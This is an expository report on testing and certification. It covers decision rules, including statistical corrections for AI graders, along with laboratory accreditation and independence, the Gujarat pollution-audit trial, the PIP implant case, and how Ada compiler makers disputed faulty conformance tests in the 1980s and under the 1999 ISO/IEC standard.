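Checking by hand becomes expensive with many thousands of outputs, and laboratories may want to use one AI model to grade another. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose measuring the grader's mistakes and moving the limit to match. People label a small sample of outputs, and the laboratory compares their labels with the grader's. It estimates the true positive rate (TPR), the share of unacceptable outputs that the grader fails, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable outputs that it fails. If the real limit is α, the limit on recorded failures becomes:

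α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

For the grader in the example, the limit becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%. A system with a real failure rate of 0.2% has a recorded rate of 1.2%, which is now under the limit.

The laboratory must then subtract a margin for chance, much like a guard band. With 3,000 trials and exact knowledge of the grader's error rates, the formula gives a passing limit of about 1.57%, and the good system passes roughly 97% of the time. In practice the laboratory has to estimate those error rates. If it estimates the 1% false positive rate from 1,000 acceptable outputs, the limit falls to 1.33%. With only 100 outputs it falls to about 0.3%, and the good system has practically no chance. (The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is rough for such small numbers.)

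When the limit is as low as 1%, this correction is not worthwhile. People who have already labelled 1,000 randomly chosen outputs can use those labels directly, without an AI grader. If they allow up to four failures, a system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.2% of the time has about a 95% chance. The sample from the 0.2% system would also contain only about two real failures, far too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The correction looks more promising for looser limits. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the AI grader. Even there, every practical method did worse than an ideal version with exactly known error rates, and their method beats human labelling alone only if the grader is good enough.

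Another option is to let the grader decline to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI grader that is unsure first searches the web for evidence, and if it is still unsure it passes the case to a person. The designers set the cut-off so that, with high confidence, the share of wrong verdicts among those the grader gives stays below a chosen level. Declining to answer resembles UKAS's "undetermined" outcome. The chosen level has to be very low, because a 1% error rate was enough to make the good system above fail. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish wrongful passes from wrongful failures, which have very different effects on the final verdict.

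### Which rule to use

The all-pass rule suits a requirement without exceptions and a product that behaves the same way on every run. One genuine failure then proves that the product does not conform, however many other tests it passes. The rule requires every test to be correct, or at least that someone can remove incorrect tests quickly.

A *threshold rule* sets a minimum score, such as 95% of tests passed. It works better when some tests are faulty. A correct compiler that failed all 66 of the tests withdrawn in 1985 and passed the rest would have scored 96.9% and passed. But a 95% threshold would also allow 108 real faults, whatever they were, and passing the other 2,054 tests would not help a buyer who depends on one of the broken features.

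A *statistical rule*, like the one with 299 trials, suits a requirement about a rate. Unlike a bare threshold, it lets the laboratory state before testing begins the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. Those risk estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions about sampling, independence and grading.

The choice of rule also affects whether anyone reports faulty tests. Under the all-pass rule, one wrong test can keep a maker from getting its certificate, so the maker has a strong reason to find the fault and prove it. TeleSoft went through seven tests this way. A maker that scores 97% against a threshold of 95% has little reason to report wrong tests, and they may stay in the suite for years. No rule gives makers a reason to report tests that are too easy, so someone else has to look for those.

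## How accredited laboratories test, certify and stay independent

Every decision rule depends on the laboratory having run the right tests on the right product and recorded what happened. The Ada procedure is meant to ensure this by splitting an assessment into steps, so that the maker, the laboratory and the Authority each check the work in turn.

### From test suite to certificate

The laboratory first prepares a customised copy of the test suite, with the maker's values filled in and the tests for unclaimed annexes left out. The client runs this copy on its own. If the client submits the results, it must also tell the laboratory what to expect from the official run.

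Under the ISO/IEC procedure, the laboratory helps the client get disputed tests settled before a site visit, because a faulty test discovered only during the visit could waste the trip.

The next step is *witness testing*. The laboratory's staff check the identity of the compiler and the computer, watch the laboratory's own copy of the suite being loaded onto the machine, and supervise the rest of the run in person. This makes it hard for a maker to substitute a different compiler for the one on the certificate, or to edit a test that its compiler fails. But the staff don't look inside the compiler, so one built to recognise the published tests could still pass. The main protection against that is the declaration the maker has to sign.

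The laboratory then drafts a test report that identifies the compiler, its settings, the computer and the suite version, and lists any failures and any departures from the normal method. The client may comment on the draft, and the laboratory changes it where appropriate. This helps catch factual errors but also lets the client press for softer wording. The laboratory must keep its original observations and enough detail for someone to repeat each test, so a later reviewer could check whether a change was justified.

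If the compiler passed, the Authority reviews the report and, if it agrees, countersigns the certificate. If the compiler failed, the laboratory gives the report only to the client, so the Authority sees the failure only if someone brings it a dispute. This is reasonable because clients have reason to complain about a wrong failure but not about a wrong pass.

Reports of successful assessments are public by default. However, if a client or maker asks in writing for confidentiality, the laboratory and the Authority must suppress all public information about the assessment.

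Keeping failures private encourages makers to submit products for testing, because they can fix a fault and try again without embarrassment, but buyers never learn how many attempts a certified product needed. This does little harm with compilers, because a compiler with an unrepaired fault will normally fail the same test at every laboratory. It matters much more for products whose output varies from run to run, because a maker could repeat the test until a bad system passed by luck, and the public would see only the pass. Laboratories testing such products would need to register each attempt before it begins.

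### What an accreditation body checks

ISO/IEC copied many of its requirements for Ada laboratories from ISO/IEC Guide 25. ISO/IEC 17025 has since replaced that guide and is now the general standard for testing laboratories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17011, covers the accreditation bodies that decide whether a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an accreditation body, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. Its rules, which NIST published in the Federal Register in 2001, set out how accreditation works.

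Accreditation applies to a *scope*, a list of particular tests, so a laboratory's accreditation for asbestos analysis does not show that it can test compilers. To add a test to its scope, a laboratory must meet the criteria for that test. It may put the programme's logo only on reports of tests within its scope.

Assessors visit a laboratory before its first accreditation, during the first renewal year and every two years after that. They work from checklists so that laboratories receive comparable treatment. They inspect equipment, quality procedures and training records, and watch the staff carry out tests. The laboratory then has thirty days to correct any deficiencies or submit a plan to correct them.

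NIST may also visit at other times, sometimes without notice. Three laboratories objected that unannounced visits would disrupt their work. NIST kept the rule and said it expected ISO/IEC 17011, then a draft, to require short-notice visits.

Laboratories must also take part in *proficiency tests*. Typically, an organiser sends the same material to several laboratories and compares their results with each other or with a known value. Skipping a round counts as a deficiency. For asbestos, NIST automatically suspended any laboratory that failed two out of three consecutive rounds. NIST doesn't publish how individual laboratories performed, so a client can't tell an excellent laboratory from one that barely passed.

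A suspended laboratory must stop using the logo for the affected tests until it has fixed the problem. Revocation is slower because the laboratory has thirty days to appeal to the Director of NIST, and an appeal puts the revocation on hold.

These checks are better at finding incompetence than dishonesty. A laboratory knows when an assessor is present and which samples belong to a proficiency test, so the checks show how well it can work, but not how it ordinarily treats paying clients.

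Accreditation doesn't guarantee independence either. A manufacturer's in-house laboratory may join the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme for laboratories that test medical devices, according to the FDA's *Testing Laboratories*. The Ada programme doesn't allow this.

The FDA adds its own checks. A laboratory can apply to the FDA only after a body that the FDA recognises has accredited it under ISO/IEC 17025. Depending on the risk, the FDA may read the accreditation body's latest report, sit in on its next assessment or audit the laboratory directly. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it had withdrawn accreditation from certain laboratories after such audits, in some cases because it doubted the integrity of their data. These laboratories had all satisfied an accreditation body before they entered the programme. The FDA doesn't say how many laboratories it audited, so it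 isn't possible to tell from the withdrawals how common the problem is.

Buyers often need to rely on a laboratory in another country, so accreditation bodies sign agreements to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. APAC (2026), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, says these agreements let countries accept each other's test reports and certificates. On 1 January 2026, the agreement of a new organisation, Global ACI, replaced two older worldwide agreements, according to *Global ACI FAQs* (2026) by A2LA, a US accreditation body. Many laws still name the old agreements, and Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) allows those references to stand while governments update them.

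### Complaints about a laboratory

A client can complain about a laboratory's conduct if, for example, its staff leave the room during a witnessed run or give the client's confidential results to a competitor. A petition challenges the test itself, so it can succeed even if the laboratory did everything right. When TeleSoft objected to C35904A, the test was at fault.

Complaints and petitions also have different remedies. A complaint may lead to a repeated test, better procedures or the suspension of the laboratory. A successful petition changes or removes a test for every later maker, whichever laboratory it uses. If the laboratory handled both, it could rewrite the tests. If the test's owner handled both, language experts would have to settle procedural disputes, such as who was present during a test.

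Complaints normally start with the laboratory. The Ada procedure requires each laboratory to record all complaints, from clients or anyone else, and to review its work promptly if a complaint casts doubt on the quality of its tests. A2LA tells people to approach the laboratory first and may ask for proof that they did. A2LA says that ISO/IEC 17011 gives it little power to intervene unless the laboratory ignores the complaint or handles it badly. This keeps trivial complaints away from the accreditation body, but the laboratory is then the first to hear about its own misconduct. The FDA reduces that problem by requiring an annual report on how each laboratory handled its complaints.

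The Ada programme separates the two less clearly. It uses the term "test issue" both for disagreements about the tests and for any disagreement between a laboratory and its client about how the assessment went. The Authority rules on both kinds. Anyone can raise a technical issue, but only a laboratory and its client can raise a procedural one.

### When the product changes

A test result applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Makers fix bugs, add features and move their products to new computers, but they don't want to pay for a new assessment after every change.

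In an April 2026 article, *The Pressures of Similarity*, A2LA reports that laboratories increasingly face requests to apply existing results to other products. Some customers want new model numbers added to a report years after the test. Others want one tested sample to count for a whole range of models that supposedly differ only in their labels or built-in software. Some regulators, particularly outside the United States, insist that the report name the exact part a company is importing.

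A2LA argues that a laboratory shouldn't rely on its accreditation to extend a test report to products it didn't test. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory reports what it found in the item it tested. Deciding whether another product is similar enough means studying the design and judging whether the differences matter, and A2LA leaves that to the maker or to a certification scheme with rules for it. The laboratory may attach a list of other model numbers if it labels the list as the customer's information. Adding the list after the report has been issued is risky, because the maker may have changed components or moved production since the test.

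A2LA gives no figures on how often laboratories receive such requests or give in to them, and it has an interest in protecting the reputation of accredited reports. But its argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is. If a laboratory declares an untested product compliant, readers can no longer tell which claims are based on tests.

The Ada programme is a certification scheme with the kind of rules that A2LA has in mind. It offers two ways to reuse a certificate:

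| | Certification by extension | Certification by derivation |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed | The computer | The compiler, through maintenance or adaptation |
| Compatibility | Any additional computer has the same processor instructions and operating system as the tested one, or a superset of them | The same |
| New testing | None required | The client runs the suite on one computer |
| Required result | None | The new version passes every test that the original passed |
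| Maker's declaration | Yes | Yes |

Derivation must start from a compiler that a laboratory has tested in person. A laboratory may ask for evidence of the client's own test results, but it doesn't have to watch the run. This saves a lot of money, and the suite would catch only changes that broke tested features even if the laboratory watched.

Extension is the weaker of the two because nobody has to run anything on the new computer. The laboratory and the Authority check only that the claim looks reasonable. They assume that two computers with the same instructions will run a program the same way, which is usually true.

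To compensate, ISO/IEC lets any third party challenge an extended or derived certificate by showing the Authority test results in which the compiler fails to conform on a computer the certificate covers. The Authority must then at least remove or correct the public record. Outsiders can realistically do this because anyone can get the suite for no more than the cost of copying and shipping. A rival company would have the skill and the motive. But the rule requires test results, so a user who finds a bug that no test covers apparently can't use it. ISO/IEC also doesn't require anyone to warn customers who have already bought the compiler.

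A certificate can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed. The Authority must set an expiry policy for Ada certificates because both the language standard and the test suite change over time. Certificates for security products also need to expire because attackers keep finding new methods. Certificates issued under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, have an expiry date. According to CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021), a successful reassessment usually extends a certificate by five years. ISASecure's *ACSSA Certification* covers industrial control systems and requires periodic checks before the expiry date. After that date, the owner needs a new certificate and a new report.

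### The Gujarat audit trial

The client usually chooses and pays the laboratory, as in the Ada programme, so a laboratory known for strictness may lose business. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify dishonest auditors. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

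Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in the regions around two large cities and randomly placed about half of them in a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
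- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably too little to cover the measurements.
- Engineering colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The fee ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

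Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system. The auditors there didn't know this would happen, so the researchers could see how auditors behaved when they expected no check.

They were cheating on a large scale. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, airborne particles, they put only 7% of plants over the limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good to be true:

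| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued, as the table shows, with auditors still reporting far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

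Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole effect. A more direct test compared each firm's errors in the two systems. It found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and the result could have been due to chance.

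About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). This result is less secure than the one on false reports. It came mostly from water pollution, and several extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

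The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because honest reports of their pollution were likely to lead to serious penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation. Plants up to 1.5 times over the limit faced such action in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants over ten times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they also thought the changes depended on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor assigned at random. If plants still choose their auditors, lenient ones will still find work. And if the fee is too low, an honest auditor can't afford to take the measurements.

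There is some weaker evidence on two of the changes. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers hadn't assigned the bonus at random, so something else that year could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that those plants could now be checked too. There is no comparable evidence for paying from a pool, and citing the trial to support that reform alone goes beyond what it tested.

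The results from Gujarat may not carry over fully to product testing. Pollution changes from day to day, so a false reading is hard to disprove a month later. Anyone with the same compiler and the same suite can repeat an Ada test and expect the same result, so a laboratory that invented a pass could be found out. Tests that depend on judgement, or on products whose output varies, are closer to the pollution readings in Gujarat.

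### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also fail to detect a fraud it has no part in. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women and secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to assess its quality system under European medical device law. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

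A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed what PIP was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts disagreed among themselves for years, until an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

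The case mainly shows why the choice of method matters. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's procedures, but the fraud was in the implants' gel. Cutting open a few implants from a shop or hospital might have exposed it, while an announced visit gave PIP time to hide the evidence. The case is weak evidence on whether payment by the client corrupts a certifier, because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too.

### Who should choose and pay the laboratory

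Choosing the laboratory and paying it are separate jobs, so there are more options than client control or state control.

| Arrangement | Advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Simple; clients can find a specialist | Lenient or cheap laboratories win business |
| The client chooses, a pool pays | The fee can cover the full work | Clients still prefer lenient laboratories |
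| Random assignment, the client pays | Clients can't shop for a result | The fee may be too low; side payments |
| Random assignment, a pool pays | The result doesn't affect the laboratory's income | Little reason to work hard unless someone checks |
| The state runs the tests | No need to win clients | Weak inspection; pressure from officials who want the product |

State control does not guarantee strict testing. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because it thought the regulator's own inspections were failing. A government that needs a product may also be as reluctant as its maker to see it fail. When the US Department of Defense ran the Ada programme, officials granted TeleSoft the 1984 exception that let it produce results itself.

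Reputation isn't enough either. A well-known laboratory has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues accept that this helps in markets with only a few large firms. But they point out that US credit rating agencies are few and well known, and their ratings still proved unreliable. They also cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

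Random assignment also has drawbacks in specialised fields, where there may be only two or three competent laboratories and each may need months to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work needs such preparation. The rules now being developed for AI auditors will have to deal with both problems.

Letting the client choose the laboratory is probably acceptable for a suite like Ada's, because the tests are fixed, the laboratory can't reinterpret them, the Authority reviews every pass, and outsiders can rerun the suite. The case for random assignment is much stronger where a verdict depends on judgement or can't be reproduced exactly.

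Repeat checks are worth having under any of these arrangements. A second laboratory could rerun a random sample of passes without telling the first which ones it had picked. In Gujarat, repeat checks covered only one reading in five, but auditors couldn't know which readings would be checked. The whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on cutting pollution, against estimated benefits of about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call those figures far from definitive.

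## How Ada compiler makers could challenge a test

An independent laboratory that follows every rule can still fail a good compiler if the test is wrong. By the end of 1985 the US Defense Department's programme had completed 45 validations, 27 of them that year. Compiler makers had disputed 117 tests in versions 1.5 and 1.6 of the suite. Hook and Lehman report that the programme withdrew 65 of these, about 3% of the suite.

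The true share of faulty tests was probably higher than 3%, because a maker had no reason to dispute a faulty test that its compiler could pass. In August 1985 one maker objected to test C64103A, then dropped the objection and decided to pass the test. Paul Hilfinger, one of the programme's language experts, had already worked out how the test could be wrong. The test was still in use when Honeywell disputed it that autumn. Goodenough and Wichmann agreed that it was faulty, but Lehman only ruled it inapplicable to Honeywell's compiler.

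### The Fast Reaction Team

Compiler makers raised most disputes after they had set a date for their official test, so the programme needed quick answers. It got them from the Fast Reaction Team, the panel of language experts that advised the Institute for Defense Analyses. The panel had seven active members during 1985, and two more joined in December.

A maker gave its list of disputed tests to its laboratory, which passed it to the Institute. Lehman sent the tests and the maker's arguments to the panel over ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The members replied by email, and their consensus was usually clear after one round. Lehman then sent a ruling to the laboratory. Robert Knapper, a panel member from the Institute, described these rulings as binding unless the director of the Defense Department's Ada office chose a different interpretation.

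The panel aimed to answer within two working weeks. Its answers took 14.3 days on average, counting weekends, and ranged from 5 to 26 days. The slowest answer came in August and September, when American and European holidays overlapped and the network kept failing.

Lehman kept makers out of the discussion and took some care to hide their identities. TeleSoft's complaint about long text lines named Gould's operating system, but the copy Lehman sent to the panel had "our operating system" instead. Hook and Lehman thought the panel stayed focused on the technical merits because it heard no counter-arguments from makers. However, makers also could not correct misunderstandings, which is how the panel came to scorn Westinghouse's file system before it knew what the computer was.

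The maker's name was hidden, but the people involved still had overlapping jobs. Goodenough worked for SofTech, which had its own compiler in the programme, and also chaired the Language Maintenance Committee, which ruled on unclear passages in the Ada manual. Mike Hill, who forwarded TeleSoft's disputes from the laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, also signed one of his messages as SofTech. The 1999 standard barred laboratories from having organisational ties to compiler makers.

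### Two disputes about unclear wording

On 22 August 1985 Lehman sent the panel a pair of disputes from one maker.

The first concerned test CA1105B4. An Ada programmer can compile part of a program unit separately, as a *subunit*. A "with" clause at the top of the subunit lists the other units it uses. In this test the subunit lists its parent, the unit it belongs to, and the compiler must accept that. The maker cited a rule in section 10.2 of the manual, under which a subunit's "with" clauses count as if they were added to the parent's. The parent would then list itself before the compiler had seen it, which is illegal.

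Hilfinger suspected that the maker was right. Goodenough thought the maker had raised a worthy point but wanted to keep the test. The committee was due to discuss the question on 4 September, and its draft ruling supported the test. The test was also one of the oldest in the suite, and no maker had challenged it before. Knapper thought it would be disastrous for the suite's stability, or at least for how makers saw it, if the programme withdrew the test and the committee then upheld it. He preferred to wait for the committee, which did uphold the test.

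The maker also challenged test B74103F, which concerns templates (Ada calls them generics). The manual restricts where a programmer may use a type that is only half declared, but allows its use in a "type or subtype declaration". The maker argued that declaring a template's parameter also declares a type, so the compiler should accept code that the test required it to reject.

Hilfinger thought this test was correct, and Goodenough called Hilfinger's argument better than any he had thought of himself. Goodenough still recommended withdrawing the test because the wording was open to either reading, the restriction didn't seem to serve much purpose, and the test was new in version 1.6. He meant to put the question to the committee but accidentally left it off the agenda. On 17 September, 26 days after the panel received the disputes, Lehman upheld CA1105B4 and withdrew B74103F.

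The age of each test clearly affected how the panel treated it. This is reasonable, because changing an old test can upset every maker that has already complied with it. But age is weak evidence that a test is right. TeleSoft's C35904A had also gone unchallenged, and it was wrong. Earlier makers may have passed such a test by luck, or found it easier to comply than to argue.

### Rulings that did not last

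The panel answered in weeks, while the committee could take months to settle a question about the language. So when the panel ruled on an unclear passage, it was partly predicting what the committee would decide, and some of its predictions were wrong.

One of them was the ruling against TeleSoft on C94004A, B and C, the tests of tasks that outlive the main program. Three other members had backed Goodenough's view that a compiler may not abort such tasks, and it became the official ruling on 2 October. Within weeks the panel was discussing the same tests in another batch of disputes, and this time Goodenough was willing to send the question to the committee. Ron Brender of Digital Equipment was surprised. He thought an approved interpretation already supported the tests, but he couldn't find one.

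In November the committee decided that the tests were incorrect, though a postal vote could still reverse the decision. It concluded that the language does not define what happens after the main program ends, which is close to what TeleSoft had argued. TeleSoft's official test date was 4 November, so the October ruling would have required it to change its compiler to satisfy an interpretation that the committee rejected in November.

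Etienne Morel of the French compiler maker Alsys also complained that a panel's 1984 ruling on tests BC3205A and B had forced the company to make major changes to its compiler. The committee later agreed with the company, and Alsys had to change the compiler back. Goodenough thought that another organisation's arguments had persuaded the committee, but he didn't dispute the outcome.

The programme normally withdrew a test while the committee was considering it. This protected makers when the panel saw that the wording was doubtful, but it couldn't help TeleSoft, because the panel was sure of its answer. A maker in that position needs a second hearing before it has to rebuild its product.

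### A maker that argued back

Morel's complaint came up in a dispute over another test, BC3220B. A program can create an array from a template that leaves the array's bounds open, supplying the bounds when it uses the template. Alsys disagreed with the panel about whether the compiler should then treat those bounds as known in advance. Four panel members said it should, as the test required.

Alsys discovered that Brender was one of the four and contacted him. Brender told the panel that he still thought the test was right but would accept a referral to the committee. Knapper was annoyed and wondered whether Alsys had been doing some "arm twisting". Alsys staff, including Jean Ichbiah, who had led the design of Ada, then wrote to the panel directly.

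Hilfinger found a flaw in the company's reasoning, but he concluded that the manual was imprecise and that the committee would probably have to clarify it. Goodenough continued to defend the test. He worked through several small programs to show how a declaration's properties can change when a program uses a template, and noted that other makers had passed version 1.6 without objecting.

Hook and Lehman count only one dispute that year in which a vendor came back with more arguments, apparently this one. The panel agreed to refer it to the committee because the vendor, who sat on that committee, would otherwise have had to make a change he considered incorrect. That was considerate, but the same reason would not have helped a maker with no seat on the committee. By December the panel's membership list included Henry Dancy of Alsys, who had argued against the test in October.

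Letting a compiler maker approach one adjudicator privately is a bad way to settle disputes. But the exchange with Alsys produced some of the most careful reasoning that Hook and Lehman reprint, while many disputes received only a line or two. The panel could have had that benefit without the lobbying by letting every maker send one written reply to all the members.

Some makers received too little explanation of a ruling to reply to it. A customer of the German laboratory IABG lost its dispute over test C37011A and refused to accept the ruling unless someone cited the clauses that supported it. Lehman's first answer had cited none, and he admitted to the panel that he did not find Hilfinger's citation very convincing. Goodenough then wrote out the full argument.

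### Early and late makers

The disputes over versions 1.5 and 1.6 lasted twelve months, and the programme withdrew tests throughout that period. Makers that validated early therefore had to pass some tests that later makers did not.

An early maker might have changed a correct compiler to satisfy a wrong test, without knowing when it would have to change the compiler back. Certificates lasted only a year, so every maker would soon face a newer version of the suite, but nobody had published a schedule for the return of corrected tests. Buyers also had no assurance that two compilers certified under the same version of the suite had been through the same tests.

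In an ordinary assignment, Ada lets a compiler renumber an array to fit its destination, for example by putting values numbered 1 to 3 into places numbered 2 to 4. In 1985, the test C37011A checked that a compiler does *not* do this when it fills in the default value of part of a record. An earlier version had checked the opposite, so a compiler built to pass it would fail the 1985 test. Goodenough recalled that someone had written the earlier version before the language standard was final, expecting the standard to allow renumbering in this case. The standard did not allow it, and nobody remembered that the test existed.

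Poor record-keeping made things worse. The tests that the programme withdrew from version 1.6 included 25 already withdrawn from version 1.5. Hook and Lehman thought that the maintenance organisation should have corrected these tests or left them out. They had asked it for a current list of tests and a schedule for the corrected ones, without success. Validation reports also gave different totals for the number of tests in the same version.

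They recommended that the programme issue regular statistics on each version of the suite. They also wanted the panel to continue as it was, perhaps with a certificate of thanks for its members.

### The procedure in the 1999 standard

When the Defense Department handed over the programme, ISO/IEC described having a single authority resolve disputes as one of the programme's three key elements. Under the final draft of the 1999 standard, the Ada Conformity Assessment Authority does that job and takes over the work of both the Institute and the Fast Reaction Team.

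Anyone may raise a technical issue about a test. The Authority and the laboratories together write a common procedure document that lists the kinds of issue a laboratory may settle alone. Questions about the meaning of the language standard go to the Authority, so that all makers get the same answer. The 1985 panel sometimes misjudged the language, but its mistakes applied equally to every maker.

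The Authority analyses the issue and consults advisory groups "as needed", and it decides when they are needed. The rules on test issues don't specify who should sit on these groups or what a member with a conflict of interest should do.

ISO/IEC names three possible outcomes, without ruling out others:

| Outcome | Effect | A similar ruling in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The test stands and the compiler must pass it | CA1105B4, on the subunit that lists its parent |
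| Withdrawal | Laboratories stop using the test, though a corrected version may return | B74103F, on template parameters |
| Modification | The Authority changes the test's code, how a laboratory runs it or how it grades the result | AE2101A, which Westinghouse could split into two halves |

The draft also deals with much of the confusion that Hook and Lehman described. The public list of modified tests gives each one an effective date, after which every assessment must use the new version. The Authority should choose a date that disrupts current assessments as little as possible, normally at least three months after it publishes the change. ISO/IEC requires no such date for withdrawn tests, which makes sense because removing a test, unlike changing one, can't make a passing compiler fail.

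This gives makers fair warning, but it doesn't help a maker that has already rebuilt its compiler around a wrong test. The 1985 makers also wanted a fixed time limit for rulings and reasons for each one. The rules on test issues require neither, although the Authority must rule "in a timely manner".

Substantive additions to the suite need a clearly defined start date as well, and at least six months of public review. Reviewers can catch some errors in that time, but the earlier programme's experience suggests that they will miss many. That programme also allowed six months for review before each version came into use, yet the maintenance organisation usually removed faulty tests one to three months after it came into use, when makers were running the suite because they had to pass it.

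New tests are especially likely to be wrong. In October 1995 Intermetrics validated a compiler with the suite for the transition to the revised language, Ada 95. The Ada Validation Facility reported that the programme had by then withdrawn 313 tests from that suite. Most of the suite consisted of older tests with small changes, and the programme had withdrawn about 7% of these. It had withdrawn a larger share of the newly written tests, including 15 of the 55 on object-oriented programming and 17 of the 27 on the predefined language environment. A suite's owner should expect many petitions after every major revision and have enough experts ready to deal with them.

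### The British objection

The right of outsiders to raise an issue was a late addition to the standard. In 1985 the programme already accepted disputes from people with no test date, but it handled them slowly. Dave Babcock of the computer company Rolm sent in three disputes on 30 September. The Institute overlooked them because they hadn't come from a maker awaiting validation, and Babcock waited four weeks for the panel's replies.

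One of Babcock's disputes exposed a bad test, C48008A. He argued that it required events to happen in the wrong order when a program creates an object and an error occurs. Goodenough thought the argument was wrong but the conclusion was probably acceptable, because an approved interpretation already left part of the order open. In November the committee decided that the test should be dropped, though an adjudicator who considered only Babcock's argument would have kept it.

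The sixth draft of the ISO/IEC standard gave people like Babcock no clear way to challenge a test. The international working group for Ada approved the draft by seven votes to none, but the British national body attached a long list of comments. ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG9's *Disposition of Comments on the Working Group Ballot of WG9 N354* contains those comments and the editor's replies.

The British complained that outsiders had no way to challenge the correctness of the test suite. The Authority decided what was in the suite, the laboratories chose the Authority, and an association of compiler makers could sponsor it. The British argued that these parties might together adopt a suite that did not fully match the language standard. They wanted the Authority to add, change or withdraw tests whenever ISO/IEC directed it to, so that it would not end up outside the control of ISO's members.

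The editor accepted the comment and made two changes in the seventh draft. The rules on disputes now made clear that people other than laboratories and their clients could raise test issues, and a new clause required the Authority to be "responsive" to ISO/IEC and its working group on changes to the tests and on interpretations of the language in disputes. The editor also added the procedure for outsiders to contest extended and derived certificates.

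The British did not get everything they wanted, since a duty to be responsive is weaker than a duty to obey. The final draft also kept a sentence they had objected to, which lets only the Authority settle questions of interpretation. The draft doesn't specify whose view would prevail if the Authority and the working group disagreed about a test. In practice the working group could probably prevail by clarifying the language standard itself, but that takes much longer than a ruling on a test.

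The British worry was reasonable, since makers have little reason to petition against tests that are too lenient. If makers also sponsor the Authority, complaints about such tests have to come from others. In 2015, a user with no certificate at stake reported the GNAT bug, and the report led to a new test. But outsiders need to know the language well and get no reward for petitioning, so having the right to petition won't be enough to produce many complaints.

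### When anyone can run the suite

The dispute procedure officially remains in force, since ISO confirmed the standard in 2026. Formal testing had already lost much of its importance by then, for reasons that Randy Brukardt, who maintains the test suite, explained in a January 2018 online discussion, *Re: Five Years After*.

Brukardt thought the suite was still very useful. Compiler makers get an independent set of tests that is especially good at revealing features they forgot to implement, and users get compilers that accept essentially the same language. As evidence, he cited the fact that he was paid every year to maintain and extend the tests.

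He considered formal testing worth much less now that computers were fast enough to run the whole suite in a few hours. A customer could check a maker's claim in a day or two without paying a laboratory, so he had been spending some time on tools that make self-testing easier. Anyone who wanted formal testing by a third party could still get it.

Brukardt gave no figures for how many makers still sought certificates, and faster computers can't be the whole explanation. The Defense Department had created much of the demand by requiring tested compilers, and it gave up the programme in 1998. Maciej Sobczak, whose message Brukardt was answering, gave another reason, writing that builders of safety-critical systems need more assurance than the suite can provide and that nobody else cares about validation.

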